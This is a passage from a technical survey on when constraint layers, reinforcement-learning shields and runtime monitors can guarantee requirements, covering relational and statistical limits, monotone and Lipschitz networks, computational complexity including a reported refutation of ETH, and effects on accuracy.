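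*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that masking an answer can't do harm if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer. Masking divides the correct answer's probability by totals that are at most one, so the probability can only rise or stay the same.

This is compatible with the distortion described above, because the two results use different baselines. Suppose the correct text is the one that starts with B. The model writes it 10% of the time with or without a mask, so masking does no harm, but sampling from the correct distribution would produce it 92% of the time.

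In experiments with eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masks that encoded some knowledge of the task helped most. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, the mask allowed only four-letter answers. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.9% for one of the better models and from 60.7% to 66.1% for one of the smallest.

The theorem doesn't cover masks applied to the reasoning itself, and these masks can exclude good lines of thought. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when a model had to review its own work in a prescribed structure. The drop is statistically borderline (p = 0.059), with 23 answers going from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models are harmed most, because a rigid schema leaves them no room for working notes. In code generation, however,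 *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a small model gained more than a large one when the constraint matched the target language. The findings may differ because code with a well-fitted grammar doesn't need such notes in the output. The practical advice is to let the model reason freely and mask only the final answer.

### Shields and safety games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, and it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action after which the agent might no longer be able to stay safe.

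The designer finds these actions by solving a safety game between the controller and the environment. The controller chooses an action, and the environment responds in the worst way the model allows. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the run in safe states whatever the environment does.

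Take a cart on a track that ends at a wall. Its speed can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step, the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one. The cart then moves as many cells as its new speed, and if it is moving, it may slide one cell further. It must never hit the wall. The solution starts with all states in which the cart hasn't crashed and removes the hopeless ones in rounds:

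1. At speed 2, even braking moves the cart one or two cells, so states with fewer than two free cells go. At speed 3, braking moves it two or three cells, so states with fewer than three go.
2. At speed 3 with three or four free cells, braking avoids an immediate crash but can leave the cart at speed 2 with at most one free cell. The first round removed those states, so these go as well.
3. Nothing more goes, and the game is solved.

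The shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to one of the remaining states. The result depends on the speed that the action would produce:

| New speed | Free cells needed to avoid a crash in this step | Free cells the shield requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |

At speed 1 with four free cells, a check of only the next step would let the cart accelerate. The shield blocks this because the cart could then be one cell from the wall at speed 2, where braking may not be enough. Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions lead only to remaining states, so a cart that starts in one of them never crashes, however the agent learns.

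The shield's guarantee doesn't hold if the model of the environment is wrong. On ice, the cart might slide two cells instead of one. The shield would still allow speed 1 with two free cells, and the cart could hit the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach. In their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

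The other difficulty is the number of states. With up to nine free cells, the cart has 40 states, and five such carts together have 40⁵, or about 102 million. A requirement that depends on past events multiplies this number further, because the game must also track the state of the requirement's automaton.

### What a monitor can and can't enforce

Some systems can only watch a program and halt it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that such a monitor can guarantee only safety properties, which state that nothing bad ever happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it, so the monitor can halt the run just before that moment. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, the actions in a run must be enough to decide whether it complies, and no earlier part of a compliant run may contain anything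 bad.

Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for example that the cart reaches a station. After any finite number of steps, the cart could still arrive later, so the monitor can never detect a violation that would justify halting the run. Halting would also prevent the cart from ever arriving.

Even some safety properties are unenforceable, because a monitor can't prevent everything it observes. It can stop a program from sending a message, but it can't stop time from passing, so it can't enforce a rule that the program must reply within a minute. Halting also works only if the halted system is safe, and the cart keeps moving if its controller is switched off at speed 3.

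A monitor that can also hold back and insert actions can enforce more requirements. Suppose a program must eventually record every withdrawal from an account. The monitor can hold back each withdrawal until the program records it, then release the withdrawal and the record together. If the program never records the withdrawal, the monitor never releases it, so the requirement still holds. This method works only for actions that can be delayed, so it can't be used for braking.

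The unclosed braces in constrained decoding are a liveness failure. Ordinary masking ensures that the text can always become valid, but not that it ever does. A limit of 128 tokens changes the requirement from "eventually valid" to "valid by token 128", which is a safety property that the countdown enforces. In the cart game, standing still for ever is safe, so the shield never makes the cart go anywhere. Adding a deadline and a step counter, as in decoding, would remove the states from which the cart isn't guaranteed to reach the station in time. *Follow the STARs* (2025) deals with shields for ω-regular requirements, a class that includes "eventually" without a deadline.

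## Which requirements can no output layer guarantee?

The guarantees described so far are all for pointwise requirements, which can be checked from one input and its output. Besides liveness, a constraint layer also can't enforce requirements that compare the outputs for several inputs. For example, a lender may need to show that more debt never lowers an applicant's predicted risk of default. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulators impose rules of this kind in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

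### The argument

Suppose a layer leaves every permitted output unchanged.

1. Take any function g whose value g(x) lies in the permitted set S(x) for every input x.
2. The guarantee has to hold for every network, so let the network compute g.
3. Each raw output g(x) is already permitted, so the layer returns it unchanged and the whole system computes g.
4. If g breaks some requirement, the layer doesn't guarantee that requirement.

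The layer therefore guarantees only the properties that all such functions share, so it can't guarantee a relational requirement that even one of them breaks.

The argument assumes that the network can compute any function and that the layer receives one input at a time. Real networks can't compute every function, but this rarely matters, because a counterexample usually involves only two inputs and an ordinary network can fit two given outputs. The argument also applies to layers that change permitted outputs, as long as the layer can return each permitted output for some raw output. It still applies to MultiplexNet and Soft-Radial Projection, which change permitted outputs but can come arbitrarily close to any of them.

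### Robustness, monotonicity, error rates and calibration

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a classifier as ε-robust at an input if every input within a distance of ε gets the same prediction. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 describes the colour of a lamp in an image, and a network produces these scores:

| x | TrafficLight | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
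| 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A change of 0.01 in the input switches the output from a red light to a green one. Both outputs satisfy the traffic-light rules, so CCN+ returns them unchanged.

A layer can enforce a more limited version. For an image known to show a red light, the rule "every input within 0.05 of this image is classified as a red light" is pointwise, because it compares each output with a fixed label. But this works only for images that the designer has labelled in advance.

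If inputs vary continuously, a classifier that gives more than one answer cannot be robust everywhere, because its prediction has to change somewhere. Global robustness requirements therefore limit how much the scores can change, or allow an extra answer meaning "not robust here", as in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023).

Monotonicity requires that raising certain inputs never lower the output. Suppose a network may output any risk between 0 and 1, and it gives an applicant a risk of 0.3 with $10,000 of debt and 0.2 with $20,000. Each output is permitted, but together they break the requirement. The earlier diabetes rule, that risk can't fall as the period gets longer, is different because the model predicts all ten risks for a patient at once, so a layer can compare and correct them. If the model instead took the period as an input and returned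 one risk at a time, the same rule would be relational.

No output layer can guarantee equal error rates across groups, which is a statistical requirement. If both "approve" and "refuse" are permitted for every loan applicant, a network can make all its mistakes on rural applicants without the layer changing anything. The layer also doesn't have the correct answers, so it can't identify which predictions are mistakes. Even giving everyone the same prediction doesn't equalise the rates. If the system approves every applicant, and 10% of urban and 20% of rural borrowers default, its error rate is 10% for urban applicants and 20% for rural ones.

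A model is calibrated if events to which it assigns a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. No output layer can guarantee this for every population. Only an output of 1 is calibrated in a population where the event always happens, and only 0 is in one where it never happens, but a fixed system can't return both for the same input. Monotonicity doesn't have this problem. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) notes that its effect doesn't depend on the data distribution, whereas a statistical fairness measure may not carry over from training data to test data.

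### Can a layer succeed by changing permitted outputs?

A layer can guarantee a relational requirement if it rules out some permitted outputs. In the extreme case, it returns the same output whatever the network computes, which guarantees robustness but makes the network useless.

Less extreme versions leave the network some influence. For each input, the layer can return any value in some range. Different networks can produce any combination of values from these ranges, so every combination has to meet the requirement. Suppose the outputs for nearby inputs may differ by at most ε. If the ends of the range change continuously with the input, two almost identical inputs have almost identical ranges, and a network could return the lowest value for one and the highest for the other. The range can therefore be no wider than ε.

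For monotonicity, the same reasoning reduces the range to a single value, so the network has no influence. Some freedom remains if the input is divided into separate steps. With ten debt bands, for example, the layer could keep the risk between 0 and 0.1 for the lowest band, between 0.1 and 0.2 for the next, and so on. The risk would then never fall from one band to the next, but the network could adjust it only within a tenth of the scale.

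*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Two simple functions compute lower and upper bounds from the input, and the system clips the values from the main part of the network to those bounds before a simple final step. A solver searches for two inputs, and values within their bounds, that would break the requirement. Training adjusts the bounds and the final step until the solver proves that no such inputs and values exist. The guarantee then holds whatever the main part of the network computes.

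The researchers trained 15 SMiLE models to recognise handwritten zeros, and required the score to change by at most a fixed amount when every pixel changed by up to δ. At δ = 0.01, the models classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary network. At δ = 0.1, their accuracy was 95.9%. A standard attack of that size reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 66.8% and the SMiLE models' to 92.2%.

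At δ = 0.1, 90.6% of the SMiLE models' answers were both correct and provably safe from any such attack. Always answering "not zero" would score about the same, because only about one digit in ten is a zero. CROWN-IBP, a training method designed specifically for robustness, reached 99.0%, but it has to compute a proof for each image and took 11.2 seconds to process the test set, compared with 0.03 seconds for SMiLE.

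### Monotone networks

Another solution is to restrict which functions the network can represent. A network is monotone in all its inputs if its weights are never negative and its activation functions never decrease. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves this one layer at a time. If no value in a layer falls, no weighted sum of those values can fall, so no value in the next layer falls. The network's weights are the squares of unrestricted parameters, so training can't make them negative.

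*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the idea to networks with an adjustable curve on each connection. These curves rise if each coefficient is larger than the one before, so the network computes each coefficient by adding an exponential, which is always positive, to the previous one. The network is therefore monotone whatever parameters training produces. Its accuracy was 69.6% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, compared with 69.5% for SMM, an established monotone design. On heart disease data, it reached 89.6%, while the best version of SMM reached 91.3%.

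Monotone networks may need more internal features. A feature that rises and then falls is the sum of an increasing part and a decreasing part. A monotone network can store the increasing part and the negative of the decreasing part as two features. Krasnov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a monotone network needs at most twice as many features to group the examples in a dataset in the same way.

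Monotonicity can make other proofs easier. A monotone function is highest at the upper corner of any box of inputs, so a single evaluation there gives an upper limit for the whole box. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, used monotone networks in this way to prove the safety of a simulated network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables.

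### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Robustness requires a limit on how much the scores can change when the input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its scores never move more than L times as far as the input. In the traffic-light counterexample, the scores moved a straight-line distance of 0.99 while the input moved by 0.01, so L would have to be at least 99. The constants of successive layers multiply, so designers usually give each layer a constant of 1, which keeps the whole network's constant to at most 1.

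If a network has Lipschitz constant L and its highest score leads the next by m, no input change smaller than m/(√2 · L) can change which class scores highest. For m = 0.7 and L = 1, that distance is about 0.495. Brau and colleagues point out that a prediction can be stable in this way and still be wrong.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network of this type with two billion parameters on ImageNet. It classified 57.0% of test images correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with provable stability against any change of size 36/255, the size of a 36-step change (out of 255) to one colour value of one pixel. A version trained for changes of size 1 classified 41.0% correctly, and 22.4% both correctly and with provable stability against changes of that size. For the latter figure, the best earlier network of this kind in the comparison reached 14.2%. Standard transformers can't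 give this guarantee, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Some constraint layers can destroy a network's robustness or monotonicity. Projection onto a fixed convex set preserves robustness because it never moves two outputs further apart. DRL can turn a small difference between outputs into a large one. In the earlier example with a gap between 3 and 6, raw outputs of 4.4 and 4.6 become 3 and 6. CCN+ can destroy monotonicity. Suppose Red comes first in the variable ordering, and a brighter image raises Red from 0.3 to 0.7 and Green from 0.5 to 0.6. The layer leaves Green at 0.5 for the darker image but lowers it to 0.3 for the brighter one.

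### Verifying a trained network

The usual way to verify a relational requirement is to combine two copies of the network into a larger one that takes two inputs. The requirement is then pointwise for the combined network.

Testing can miss violations. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained on COMPAS with a soft penalty for non-monotone behaviour. Plots of one feature at a time looked monotone, but some inputs still broke the requirement.

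Exact verification of robustness is NP-complete for common networks, so it can be infeasible for large ones. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking monotonicity is just as hard, and that the same solvers can do both. Faster methods exist for some requirements. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) considers a requirement that takes the network's confidence into account. It analyses the differences between the two copies directly and reports significantly better performance.

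### Layers that compare several inputs

A layer that receives a whole batch of raw outputs can enforce some statistical requirements. The layer in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) changes the outputs in each batch as little as possible to make the averages of two groups nearly equal. Suppose two urban applicants score 0.7 and 0.5, and two rural applicants score 0.5 and 0.3. To make the averages equal, the layer lowers both urban scores by 0.1 and raises both rural scores by 0.1. The first urban applicant would have kept the score of 0.7 if the averages had already been equal, so an applicant's result depends on who else is in the batch.

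Equal averages within each batch don't ensure equal averages overall. For example, suppose one batch has nine urban applicants and one rural applicant, all scoring 0.9, and another has one urban applicant and nine rural ones, all scoring 0.1. Each batch meets the requirement, but the overall average is 0.82 for urban applicants and 0.18 for rural ones. Keeping the groups' proportions the same in every batch prevents this. For batches too small to allow that, Troxell and colleagues use a procedure that lets individual batches break the requirement and limits only the long-run average gap.

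The layer can also equalise the average outputs for people who have the same correct answer, which is a version of equal error rates. This requires the correct answers, which are usually available in training but not when the system is in use.

A system can also create the extra inputs itself. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This method works with any classifier, but Brau and colleagues note that its robustness guarantee is only probabilistic and that greater certainty requires more computation.

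### Guarantees by class of requirement

The table applies to layers that receive one input at a time (or one run, for sequential tasks) and must work with any network.

| Requirement | Can a layer guarantee it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy | Yes | No class has a higher threshold than any of its subclasses |
| Propositional rules | Yes | The rules have a solution, and the layer enforces them all together |
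| Linear inequalities | Yes | The inequalities have a solution |
| Either-or combinations of linear inequalities | Yes | The rules have a solution, and the layer takes account of gaps in the permitted set |
| Input-dependent requirements | Yes | Every input has a permitted output, and the layer can compute the permitted set without first having to perceive facts about the world |
| Nonlinear requirements | For some types | Exact methods cover convex sets with a known interior point and some cone constraints; more general methods reach only a tolerance |
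| Sequential safety | Yes | The run starts in a safe state, the model of the environment is correct, and the layer can replace any unsafe action |
| Relational requirements | Not in general | The layer must limit the outputs so tightly that every combination complies |
| Statistical requirements | Not in general | A layer that receives whole batches can equalise average outputs, but needs the correct answers to equalise error rates |

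## How much computation does the guarantee take?

A constraint layer needs computation at two stages. A program first compiles the requirement once, for example into CASPER's extra clauses or SPL's circuit. The layer then does the remaining work for every prediction. An hour of compilation is often acceptable, but a tenth of a second per prediction is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. A designer can move work from one stage to the other, but for some requirements no known method makes both fast.

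### Why arbitrary rules are hard to enforce

Suppose a layer accepts any formula in propositional logic. Anyone could then use it to solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a given formula:

1. Build the layer for the formula.
2. Feed it any raw output, such as a score of 0.5 for every label.
3. Check whether the result satisfies the formula.

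The guarantee ensures that the result is a solution if the formula has one. If the result fails the check, or the compiler reports a contradiction, the formula has no solution.

SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, so enforcing arbitrary formulas is NP-hard too. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP question.

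Guaranteeing only that outputs meet a fixed requirement takes little computation once a solver has found one permitted output. The layer can store that output and return it whenever the network's own output violates the requirement. Checking each prediction then takes only one pass through the requirement's clauses, but the replacement is the same regardless of what the network predicted.

Finding the permitted output closest to the network's prediction can be hard even when finding some permitted output is easy. Suppose every rule has the form "A or B", where A and B are labels, and the network predicts no labels. Predicting every label would satisfy all the rules, but finding the smallest set of labels that satisfies them is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

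SPL also has to compute Z, the total weight of the permitted outputs. If every label scores 0.5, all 2ⁿ combinations have equal weight, so Z is the share of combinations that the requirement permits. In the traffic-light example, Z is then 4/8, and multiplying it by eight gives the number of permitted outputs, four. Any method for computing Z can therefore count the solutions of a formula.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in #P. Counting the solutions of arbitrary formulas is #P-hard, and so is weighted counting, which adds up the solutions' weights. If the rules only exclude pairs of labels, as most of the ROAD-R rules do, finding a permitted output is trivial because the empty output always complies, but counting the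 permitted outputs is still #P-hard in general. CCN+ and CASPER avoid this difficulty because they never compute Z.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't establish how long a problem takes to solve, so researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three alternatives. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

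In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the bound for OpenAI's algorithm in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed length, the time is a polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by 2 to the power

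C · n · log log n / √(log n),

where C is a constant. Both algorithms also count the solutions. A month later, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages.

ETH therefore no longer supports arguments that the computation takes exponential time. Fortnow points out that the conclusions of those arguments may still be true, but they now need other support. The new algorithms also don't speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an example relevant to route planning. A natural way to require that chosen points be connected takes about n log n variables, and with that many variables the new bounds are no longer subexponential in n.

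The refutation doesn't make any existing constraint layer faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) traced the constants in the proof and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no gain over trying every combination until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

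*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) presents an improved version of the algorithm that becomes faster than the best earlier methods at smaller inputs than the original did, though these are still far larger than any real input. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, this happens at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, or 10¹²⁶, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

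Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which adds a new clause after each dead end so that the search doesn't repeat the mistake. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning. The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results above don't depend on ETH, so they still hold.

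### Few interactions keep real cases manageable

Many real requirements take much less computation than the worst case because most variables interact with only a few others. Dias and Lima give the example of 100 switches that split into two groups of 50, with no rule linking the groups. Counting the solutions for each group and multiplying the results takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

Few rule sets split so neatly, but the width of a variable ordering measures how close they come. It takes three steps to find:

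1. Draw a point for each variable and a line between any two that share a clause.
2. Go to the last variable in the ordering and connect all its earlier neighbours to one another, because compilation may produce a clause that links them.
3. Do the same for each variable before it, working back to the start.

The width w is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable has. Konathala and colleagues call it the conflict width and prove that CASPER can compile r clauses over n variables, each with at most k values, in time of order

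(r + n) × kʷ⁺¹.

The memory needed is of order n × kʷ. The width appears in the exponent because a conflict at one variable involves only that variable and its earlier neighbours, which together have at most kʷ⁺¹ combinations of values.

If 20 variables form a chain, with one rule between each variable and the next, and the ordering follows the chain, every variable after the first has one earlier neighbour. If every pair of variables has a rule instead, the last variable has 19 earlier neighbours.

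| | Chain | Every pair interacts |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses (r) | 19 | 190 |
| Width (w) | 1 | 19 |
| Bound with 2 values each | 39 × 2² = 156 | 210 × 2²⁰ ≈ 220 million |
| Bound with 10 values each | 39 × 10² = 3,900 | 210 × 10²⁰ = 2.1 × 10²² |

The bound omits a constant factor, so these figures show how the work grows but not the actual number of operations. With 40 two-valued variables, the chain's figure roughly doubles to 316, while the other figure rises to about 9 × 10¹⁴.

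The bound can also be far too high. The single clause "at least one of these 20 labels" connects all 20 labels to each other, which gives a width of 19, but compiling it adds no clauses because there is no other clause it could conflict with.

CASPER couldn't compile a whole Sudoku board because the board's width is too large. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the last cell in any ordering has 20 earlier neighbours. The width is therefore at least 20, and the factor kʷ⁺¹ is at least 9²¹, or about 10²⁰. A single row has a width of 8 and a factor of 9⁹, or about 387 million.

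CASPER's step-by-step description of Warcraft paths keeps the width low. But it also permits paths that visit a square twice, so the researchers removed the loops before scoring the paths. Forbidding repeat visits would have required a rule for every pair of steps.

The ordering can greatly affect how much computation is needed. Suppose a scene has one location and 19 yes-or-no labels, each possible only in certain locations. The width is 1 if the location comes first, but 19 if it comes last, because the compiler then has to find every group of labels that leaves no possible location. However, the ordering that needs the least computation may not put the most reliably predicted variables first.

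The lowest width over all orderings is called the treewidth. Finding it is NP-hard, so programs usually use a good ordering rather than the best one. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Wietheger, 2026) notes that SAT takes linear time when the treewidth is bounded. Counting the satisfying assignments also becomes tractable.

Some formulas become tree-like once a few variables are fixed. If this happens whatever values the variables take, they form a strong backdoor. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a strong backdoor of at most b variables, if one exists, in time linear in the length of the formula but doubly exponential in b. An algorithm with a better than doubly exponential dependence on b would give a 3-SAT algorithm faster than those known in October 2026. Siam's lower bound therefore rests on a weaker assumption than ETH,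 and the refutation does not disprove that assumption.

### How orderings and formulas change circuit size

SPL needs a circuit instead of a list of clauses. Knowledge compilation turns a formula into a form that supports fast repeated calculations. One such form is the ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one label at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "permitted" or "forbidden". Branches merge when the same tests remain.

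Suppose the labels in each of ten pairs must agree. If the diagram tests the pairs one after another, it needs three test points per pair, or 30 in all. If it tests the first label of every pair before any of the second labels, it has to distinguish all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of the first labels, and it needs 3,069 test points. With 20 pairs, the totals are 60 and about 3.1 million. Counting the combinations proves this difference without assuming ETH.

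Both orderings have a width of 1 because each label interacts only with its partner. CASPER therefore has few clauses with either ordering, but the decision diagram grows enormously with one of them.

Ahmed and colleagues also use sentential decision diagrams, which divide the labels along a tree instead of a line. The tree can keep interacting labels close together. The circuit for the network's probabilities can then follow the same tree, which makes it compatible with the diagram.

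The amount of computation also depends on how the designer writes the requirement. MultiplexNet needs a list of complete alternatives, which would have trillions of entries for the 12 by 12 Warcraft maps. Ahmed and colleagues give the size of their compiled circuit as 10¹⁰. The circuit later used to test KLay on maps of this size had only 1.1 million units, though the two papers may not measure size in the same way. Both circuits describe a path by the connections it uses rather than with CASPER's step-by-step description, which was too large for SPL.

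### Compile, solve or approximate

Compilation makes most sense when the requirement is fixed, the width is low and the system makes many predictions. Once CASPER has its clauses, a graphics processor can check all the clauses for one variable in parallel. As long as the clauses fit in memory, the number of consecutive operations grows with the logarithm of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses adds about one operation.

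Konathala and colleagues measured training times on the task of adding handwritten digits. The table gives seconds per pass through the training data.

| Method | 2 digits | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 1.5 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 62.3 | 240.3 |
| CASPER with a solver | 33.7 | 94.8 | 257.6 | 815.2 | timed out |
| SPL | 4.1 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CCN+ | 26.9 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
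| CTSketch (approximate) | 0.62 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 60.9 | 239.2 |
| A-NeSI (approximate) | 11.8 | 24.7 | 66.4 | 232.3 | 995.8 |

The version with a solver also uses the compiled clauses and calls the solver only to adjust each variable's probabilities. The comparison therefore measures the computation added by repeated solver calls, not the effect of working without compilation. CTSketch took less than half as long as CASPER with two digits but nearly the same time with 1,024, so approximation saved little time on this task at the larger sizes.

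Calling a solver for each prediction makes sense when the requirement changes often or there are few predictions. Suppose compiling the requirement takes an hour and saves one millisecond per prediction, about the longest that the ROAD-R solver took. Compilation then saves time overall only after 3.6 million predictions. A car that classifies 300 boxes a second reaches that number in 3 hours and 20 minutes, but a clinic with 100 patients a day would need almost a century. If every request brings new rules, as with JSON schemas, each request has to wait while its rules are compiled.

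A solver can also need less computation for linear inequalities, because it can find the nearest permitted point in polynomial time, while eliminating variables in advance can take exponential time. Even so, CAffNet was about 20 times faster than a standard solver in its 2026 tests.

A solver for logical rules can be slow in the worst case, so a system with a deadline needs a fallback, such as a stored output that is known to satisfy the rules. The fallback preserves the guarantee but may be a poor answer.

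Giving up the guarantee is reasonable when exact methods are too slow and a violation does little harm, or when another program will check the result. It is also reasonable during training, since only the final predictions have to comply. On the small Warcraft maps, a network trained without CASPER, with the layer added only for prediction, found optimal paths 78.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a network trained with the layer. All paths were valid in both cases.

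## Do the enforced predictions become more accurate?

When a constraint layer replaces an impossible output, the replacement can be closer to the correct answer or further from it. For one type of permitted set, a short proof shows that the right correction never increases the error. In other cases, whether accuracy improves depends on the correction, the training and how accuracy is measured.

### When a correction can't increase the error

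Suppose the permitted set S is convex and contains the correct output t. Let y be the raw output and p its projection, the point in S nearest to y.

1. Because S is convex, every point on the line from p to t is permitted.
2. None of these points is closer to y than p is, so the direction from p to t can't lead towards y. In symbols, (y − p)·(t − p) ≤ 0.
3. Expanding the squared error gives ‖y − t‖² = ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − t‖² + 2(y − p)·(p − t).
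4. The last term is at least zero, so ‖p − t‖² ≤ ‖y − t‖² − ‖y − p‖².

The squared error therefore falls by at least the squared size of the correction.

In the earlier haemoglobin example, the model produced a minimum of 14 and a maximum of 11. Suppose the true values are 10 and 11.

| Output | Minimum | Maximum | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| Projection | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.92 |
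| One at a time, minimum first | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| One at a time, maximum first | 11 | 11 | 1 |

Projection reduces the error, as the proof shows it must. Correcting one variable at a time reduces the error more than projection does if the layer starts with the accurate value, but increases it if the layer starts with the wrong one. Although the permitted set is convex, the proof doesn't cover these corrections because they don't return the nearest permitted point.

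The proof also applies only to straight-line distance. Suppose the second output must be half the first, the correct output is (0, 0) and the raw output is (1, 0). The projection is (0.8, 0.4), which lowers the straight-line error from 1 to about 0.89 but raises the total absolute error from 1 to 1.2.

Forecasters use the same idea, for example to make regional sales forecasts add up to the national one. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) found larger improvements when the projection weighted the variables differently, such as with weights based on past forecast errors. If the minimum in the haemoglobin example had been less reliable than the maximum, such weights would have made the layer change the minimum more.

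### Permitted sets with gaps or curves

The proof fails if S isn't convex. For example, suppose a number must lie between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 8, the raw output is 4 and the truth is 6. The nearest permitted value is 3, so the error rises from 2 to 3. But moving to the nearest permitted output can at most double the error, because that output is no further from the raw output than the truth is.

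Enforcing a nonlinear equation can also make a prediction less accurate. Suppose the output must lie on a circle of radius 1. Projecting a point from outside the circle never increases the error, because its nearest point on the circle is also its nearest point in the whole disc, which is convex. Projecting a point from inside the circle can increase the error. If the raw output is (0.1, 0) and the truth is (−1, 0), projection moves the output to (1, 0) and increases the error from 1.1 to 2. In *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) prove an exact theorem on error reduction for surfaces whose curvature keeps the same sign, but only probabilistic guarantees for other surfaces. In simulations for *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, projection improved forecasts about 80% to 90% of the time even in the worst cases.

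Sets of yes-or-no labels aren't convex either. Suppose the correct labels are TrafficLight and Red, and the network predicts only Red. Adding TrafficLight corrects the prediction. Removing Red is an equally small change, but it raises the number of wrong labels from one to two.

Exact match counts only completely correct outputs. If every correct output meets the requirement, any prediction that breaks it already counts as wrong, so adding a layer that changes only those predictions can't lower a finished network's exact match, however poor the replacements are. It also can't raise exact match by more than the violation rate. Measures that give credit for individual labels can fall, which is how minimal repairs could lower the accuracy of all six ROAD-R models.

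### A controlled comparison

Buleshnyi and colleagues built a generator of artificial tasks, NeSySy, to find out when enforcement helps. In the main comparison, each task has ten input numbers and 15 yes-or-no labels. The generator draws random clauses with three alternatives each and ensures that at least one combination of labels satisfies them all. A separate neural network then assigns labels to random inputs, and a solver replaces any forbidden combination with the nearest permitted one. Each dataset has 5,000 examples, 70% of them for training.

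The researchers compared a plain network with three alternatives:

- a network trained with the CCN+ layer in place
- the plain network with a solver that changes as few labels as possible at prediction time
- a sequential model that predicts each label from the plain network's scores and the labels it has already chosen

The sequential model isn't given the rules, so it has to learn them from the examples. It keeps the three most promising partial outputs at each step and returns the most probable complete one.

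The next table shows the change in exact match, in percentage points, compared with the plain network. More clauses per label mean a tighter requirement.

| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver | Sequential model | Violation rate: plain network | Violation rate: sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
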